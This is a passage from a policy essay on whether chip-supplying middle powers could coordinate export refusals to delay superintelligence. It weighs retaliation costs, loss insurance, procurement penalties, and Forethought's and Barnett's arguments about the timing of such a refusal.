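Acting jointly weakens retaliation as well as deepening the shortage. In the invented case with all four refusing, the target inflicted $5 billion of damage on each member, and a concession worth $60 billion to each was not enough to keep them together. If the target limited the damage to $1 billion each because it needed to keep trading with them, the concession required would fall to $57.5 billion each, so the $60 billion on offer would hold the coalition together without penalties.

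The target could concentrate its punishment on one member. Suppose it did $5 billion of damage to one state and none to the other three. The four members could insure each other by splitting the loss equally, at $1.25 billion each. A member would then stay if the concession was worth more than $58.75 billion to it, which is again below the $60 billion. Without insurance, the punished state would leave. This insurance doesn't reduce the total loss, so it helps little if the target punishes every member equally.

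Governments would have to agree on the shares in advance and pay quickly, since a car factory can't keep running without parts while they negotiate. They would also have to decide which losses counted. A tariff is easy to measure, but a company that loses an American contract may not know whether retaliation was the reason.

Brookings describes other ways to withstand pressure, though for a coalition that builds its own AI capacity rather than one that withholds supplies. Members could buy AI chips together and hold some in reserve, design their software to move between cloud providers, and keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a fallback. These would be especially useful if access were suddenly cut off, because no government can recall a copy that a country already holds.

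Brookings also offers a practical penalty. Members would commit a share of their public purchasing to one another's companies, and a member that stopped contributing would lose access to those contracts and to shared computing. Public authorities in the European Union alone spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. A defector that lost even €4 billion a year in sales would face roughly the penalty that kept the four invented suppliers together. But trade rules limit how far governments may favour particular suppliers, and Brookings admits that Europe has often failed at such joint projects.

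No fund can insure a country against invasion. Other members could promise troops or weapons, but South Korea would probably not trade an American guarantee for a Dutch one. The coalition's most exposed members might therefore have to contribute in less provocative ways, such as not increasing production when the others refuse. In the invented case, this would prevent substitution without making them stop existing sales. If one state refused and the other three kept their deliveries constant, the unmet share would rise from zero to 25%.

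### When to refuse

Forethought, a research organisation, argued in a 2026 essay that middle powers with influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, will lose more leverage the longer they wait. Forethought thinks American companies are the most likely to develop superintelligence, and that the United States could then produce as much as 99% of the world's output. At that point, the United States would no longer need its allies' chips or diplomatic support. Forethought therefore argues that the middle powers should bargain while the United States still needs them to compete with China.

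The essay recommends that middle powers first secure access to the best AI systems through measures such as hosting data centres, buying stakes in AI companies and supporting American foreign policy. They would also develop relations with China so that they could threaten to sell it chips and equipment if the United States cut them off. Later they would demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse to help crush other countries. The essay also suggests enforcing a deal of chips for AI access by letting allies destroy American data centres if Washington broke its word, though it is hard to imagine the United States agreeing to that.

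Forethought acknowledges that the United States might refuse to slow down, and that alarming the middle powers might speed up the race. It also acknowledges that a superintelligence that could not be turned against other countries would require people to hand over power to AI permanently, and that nobody knows how to verify such an arrangement. Commenters on the essay added that most middle powers are poorly placed to build many data centres, and asked whether these countries would stay together or make separate deals with Washington.

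The essay's main goal is access, although it lists pressure for a pause among the benefits of stronger middle powers. For a government trying to prevent superintelligence, threatening to sell to China is self-defeating, because the sale would move the inputs to another frontier project. American export rules would also make the threat difficult to carry out. But the argument about timing does not depend on that threat and applies to any refusal.

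The earlier formula for the delay from a one-year halt in chip deliveries gives some idea of how waiting could weaken a refusal. The faster training becomes more efficient, the sooner a project makes up for missing chips. If AI took over research and raised the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to sixtyfold, a halt would cause about 60% less delay than if the suppliers had acted earlier.

*The Closing Window* gives further reasons to act soon. Barnett sorts the developments that could end governments' ability to restrain AI by how easily they can be reversed. Chips that have spread widely are hard to collect, and progress in training methods or the creation of a dangerous model is almost impossible to undo. If a supplier waited until AI could automate research on existing chips, the project would have less need of what the supplier withheld.

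Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and therefore recommends acting early. The same uncertainty can also be a reason to wait, because a government that refuses before the danger is visible will have trouble explaining the losses to voters, and its partners will be quicker to defect. Barnett also writes about governments in general, envisages a regime built around the United States and China, and does not show that the suppliers could act without them.

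Leverage might also grow before it shrinks. Forethought itself points out that factories, robots and semiconductors are highly complementary to powerful AI, so better AI makes them more valuable. A project with very capable software would want chips even more than today's projects do, and for a while it would still have to buy them from the same suppliers. AI might eventually help design replacements for ASML's machines, but someone would still have to build and test them.

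Refusing early has a drawback that follows from Barnett's argument, though the paper does not discuss it. He thinks governments should preserve the concentration of chipmaking in a few places. A failed refusal would give the United States a strong reason to pay for rival suppliers, much as governments did after China's rare-earth controls. The suppliers would lose their leverage, and later governments would have more factories to watch. A short trial refusal, meant only to prove that the coalition was serious, could do this damage without winning anything.

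The suppliers could reduce this risk by agreeing now and refusing later. A pact could set out what each member would withhold, how the members would share losses and what event would oblige them to act. Since nobody can measure how close a system is to superintelligence, the trigger would have to be something easier to observe, such as a large developer turning inspectors away. The pact might provoke some diversification, but less than a shortage would.

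The trigger would have to allow for some refusals working more slowly than others. A halt to EUV exports takes much longer to have an effect than a halt to memory exports, so the Netherlands would have to stop its exports a year or more before South Korea for both refusals to reach full effect at the same time.
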